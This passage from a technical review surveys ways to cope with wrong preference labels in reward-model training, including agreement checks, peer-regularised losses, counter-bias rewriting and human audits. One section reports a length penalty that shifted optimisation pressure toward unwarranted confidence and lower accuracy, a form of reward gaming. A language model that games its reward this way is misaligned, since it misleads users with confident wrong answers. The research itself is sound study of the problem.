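| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The worst losses came in the fourth and fifth rounds, which most studies of self-rewarding never reach. It is less clear how much of CREAM's advantage comes from measuring agreement. When Wang and colleagues replaced the measured agreement, C, with a constant chosen by trial, accuracy after two rounds was 81.29. CREAM did better with C, but C is a single number per round, so the gain could come from changing the value between rounds, or from chance.

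### Errors that all the models share

Suppose two models are each right on a share a of all pairs and agree with each other on a share g. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. So both are right on a − (1 − g)/2 of the pairs, and the accuracy of the labels they agree on is

½ + (a − ½) / g

In CREAM's second round, successive versions of the model agreed on 92% of answer pairs, while the model's ranking accuracy in tests was at most 70%. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the labels the versions agreed on would be at most about 72% accurate, barely better than the 70% for all pairs. Two models with 70% accuracy but unrelated errors would agree on only 58% of pairs, and those labels would be 84% accurate. At a given level of accuracy, the more often two models agree, the less their agreement helps identify correct labels. Wang and colleagues point out that successive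 versions tend to agree because each learns from its predecessor's labels.

Separate models can share errors too. If the 100 judgements behind LEASE's reward models favoured jerky movement, all three models could learn to favour it, and wrong labels would pass both tests. The four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study of jargon and flattery were all trained on the same preference data. On average, they conflicted with human majorities more than half the time on both jargon and vagueness, so a vote among them would probably repeat the mistake.

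Checking a model's labels against a separate model can work better than checking them against its predecessor. When Wang and colleagues used a separate reward model for this check, the weaker Llama-2's accuracy after one round was 50.2%, compared with 48.8% using its predecessor. Llama-3 gained nothing from the change. When the reward model, helped by the correct answers, supplied the labels, Llama-2 reached 59.4% after two rounds, compared with 50.5% with CREAM. Softening unreliable labels can stop a model from getting worse, but it doesn't add the information they lack.

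*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among several reward models to decide which human labels to trust when training image generators. A person may prefer one image for its beauty even though the other matches the prompt better, and a single label hides that conflict. The method, Semi-DPO, first trains the generator on pairs where the different aspects of quality favour the same image. The generator then pseudo-labels the conflicting pairs and trains on those too. A pair's pseudo-label can differ between the steps that turn noise into an image. The paper reports state-of-the-art results without new human labels. But the first stage includes no pairs that require a trade-off between, say, beauty and accuracy, so the generator has to label those by extending what it learned from easier ones. If all the reward models favour oversaturated colours, the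 pairs they agree on will reflect that bias.

### Methods that expect wrong labels

A method can adjust the loss so that wrong labels do less harm, without trying to find them. This requires a noise model, which is an assumption about how the errors arise.

Kang, He and colleagues (2023), in *STRAPPER*, developed such a loss after a technique from image classification failed on some robot tasks. The technique trains a model to give the same answer when its input changes slightly, in this case by up to half a percent. It helped on walking tasks but did badly at opening a window and pressing a button. Kang and colleagues blame what they call the similarity trap, in which two nearly identical segments should get opposite labels. For example, a smooth drive is better than a weaving one, but it becomes worse if the driver hits a pedestrian, even though only a brief moment of the segment has changed.

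Their remedy, peer regularisation, subtracts the loss on a deliberately mismatched example:

loss = L(pair 1, label 1) − L(pair 2, label 3)

The program draws pair 2 and label 3 independently, so the label carries no information about the pair. A predictor that gives every pair the same answer fits the mismatched labels as well as the matched ones, so it gains nothing.

If every label has the same chance e of being reversed, the reversals add the same amount to both terms on average, so subtracting one term from the other removes it. This leaves the loss for correct labels multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the best predictor is the same as with clean labels. Unlike the corrected version of DPO by Chowdhury and colleagues, this method doesn't require knowing e.

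The subtraction also changes how hard each label pushes. Which segment comes first in a pair is arbitrary, so a mismatched label is in effect a coin toss. With d for the score gap in A's favour, the average net loss on a pair labelled as a win for A is

log(1 + e^(−d)) − ½ [log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d)] = −d/2

Ordinary training pushes the gap by 1 − p, where p is the predictor's confidence, so the push is only 0.01 once the predictor is 99% sure. With the peer term, the push stays at 0.5 however sure the predictor is. Predictions therefore move towards 0 or 1, in line with a theorem that Kang and colleagues cite. This can help with near-identical segments, which an undertrained predictor would rate as equal. But it also makes high confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy, and STRAPPER still uses a confidence threshold to choose its pseudo-labels.

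The similarity trap concentrates errors on similar segments, so errors that come from the training process can still depend on the data. Kang and colleagues' argument for their noise model wrongly assumes that they can't. The peer term also wouldn't remove a length bias. If the labels always mark the longer answer as better, the rule "longer wins" fits the matched labels perfectly and the mismatched ones no better than chance, so it still has the lowest loss.

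On four manipulation tasks, STRAPPER matched or beat SURF, the method it builds on, but on two walking tasks the peer term made the agents perform worse. STRAPPER was also steadier than the other methods on a walking task when Kang and colleagues added simulated teacher mistakes, such as random flips and short-sighted choices. All the teachers were scripted programs, and the main comparisons averaged results over three runs.

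Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, start with two piles of text that a language model has sorted imperfectly, such as safe and dangerous answers. Suppose 80% of the first pile is really safe and 30% of the second. A warning appears in 60% of the answers in the first pile and 35% in the second. Let s be the share of safe answers with a warning and u the share of dangerous ones. Then

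0.8s + 0.2u = 0.60

0.3s + 0.7u = 0.35

so s is 0.7 and u is 0.2. The two piles together reveal how safe and dangerous answers differ, even though no single label is reliable. Asano and colleagues apply the same algebra to the training loss. The resulting classifier sorts the texts again, and the cycle repeats.

The algebra requires knowing the shares of 80% and 30%, and it assumes that the safe answers in one pile are like those in the other. If the model misfiled mainly blunt safe answers, the safe answers in the second pile would be unusually blunt and the equations would no longer hold. This risk grows after the first round, when a classifier sorts the texts by their features. Asano and colleagues estimated the shares from 50 labelled examples. If 25 came from each pile, the standard error (the typical chance error) would be eight or nine percentage points for each share. PerSPL's calibration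 curve similarly depends on a few judged examples being typical of the pool.

Accuracy still improved over five rounds on three difficult datasets, where it exceeded the accuracy of GPT-4o-based self-refinement and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The study's six datasets include safety labels for chatbot answers, but they all involve classifying single items, and the method remains untested on preference pairs.

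### Pairs built to counter a known bias

A developer who knows about a bias can create examples that counter it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took human-labelled pairs in which neither answer showed the bias and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, for instance by padding or flattery. The originally preferred answer keeps its label as the better one. This comparison rests on an assumption, but a fairly safe one, because a person had already rejected the other answer before the rewriting made it worse.

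Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons, brought the reward models closer to people in how often they preferred the biased version. The average difference fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The effect on individual judgements varied by feature.

| Feature | Change in conflict with human majorities, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
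| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was slightly weaker. The biased answer loses in every new pair, so the training still pushed the models away from both. A developer should therefore compare the model's preference with people's before adding such pairs. The three smaller changes could be due to chance, since each feature had only 100 human-judged pairs. Using the same pairs before and after does make the comparison more precise.

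Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on fixed pairs but didn't use the corrected models to train a chatbot. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that training with a corrected reward can introduce other problems. Its researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so training on the reward alone didn't cause these changes.

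According to the paper, a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models score unhedged answers as confident, so the optimisation pressure moves from length to confidence. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from this shift and how much from having less room to answer. In either case, the length penalty reduced accuracy, which measuring length alone would not reveal.

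The paper also proves that no score on a fixed test set can reliably detect such substitution. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test data the same and changes only the initial language model. In one case the correction succeeds, in another it shifts the bias to a different feature, and in a third it overcorrects. The test scores are identical in all three because the test set doesn't contain what the trained models will write.

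A published correction for length had this kind of hidden failure. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, four of the five reward models now preferred shorter answers, and three of those preferences were stronger than the original bias. Using one of the corrected models to pick the best of several answers to school math problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

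Researchers can test a correction by training a language model with and without it, then comparing the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the model's answers. None of the 30 published works in the paper's survey reports enough to show that a correction succeeded. Even a full comparison can miss changes in features that the researchers didn't measure.

### Fresh human judgements

Human judgements can reveal an error that every model shares, and the easiest step is to keep the original judgements in every round. LEASE averages the loss on judged pairs separately from the loss on pseudo-labelled ones and adds the two averages. With 100 judged pairs and 10,000 pseudo-labelled ones, each human judgement then counts 100 times as much as a pseudo-label. In the earlier example of a length bias, with 100 true labels and 820 pseudo-labels, each true label would count 8.2 times as much, more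 than the factor of about five needed there. SSPO's schedule instead lowers the weight of judged pairs as training goes on.

The original judgements don't cover habits the model acquired later. Restarting each round from the first model limits those habits, as in the experiments of Roe and colleagues, but leaves any wrong labels in place.

A developer can look for those labels with an audit, in which people judge a sample of the pairs that the model has labelled. If a share p of the labels is right, an audit of n pairs measures it with a standard error of

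√[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where a sample of 200 pairs gives 3.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy will usually be within seven points of the measured one. That is precise enough for most purposes, but the estimate applies only to the group of pairs the sample came from.

Suppose a predictor has labelled 10,000 pairs, and in 500 of them the longer answer contains padding. The predictor is right on 30% of those 500 pairs and 90% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 87%.

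| Sample of 200 | Padded pairs in the sample | Expected accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all pairs | About 10 | 87% | 2.4 points |
| From padded pairs only | 200 | 30% | 3.2 points |

A random sample could easily show 90% accuracy even if the labels on padded pairs are often wrong. Finding 200 padded pairs by random sampling would take about 4,000 judgements. If the sample is drawn only from padded pairs, 20 judgements would be enough to show that accuracy there is far below 90%.

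The suspect group is hard to choose. In the earlier length example, it has to consist of pairs where length and quality are likely to conflict. Auditing every pair in which the predictor chose the longer answer would not help. The predictor was right on 665 of those 773 pairs (86%), slightly better than its average, because longer answers usually were better. Rewriting answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, can produce suitable pairs as needed, since a padded copy adds length but no substance. Their 100 human-judged pairs per feature give a standard error of at most five percentage points, which was small enough to reveal the reward models' bias toward vagueness and jargon.

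The suspect group should also change between rounds. If a model's answers have become more confident since the last round, the next audit should include pairs that differ mainly in confidence. People have to judge these new answers. The difference between two separate audits of 200 pairs each has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so only a change of about ten points would be clear. The developer can also add audit judgements to the training data, but then needs other pairs to test whether the error has gone.
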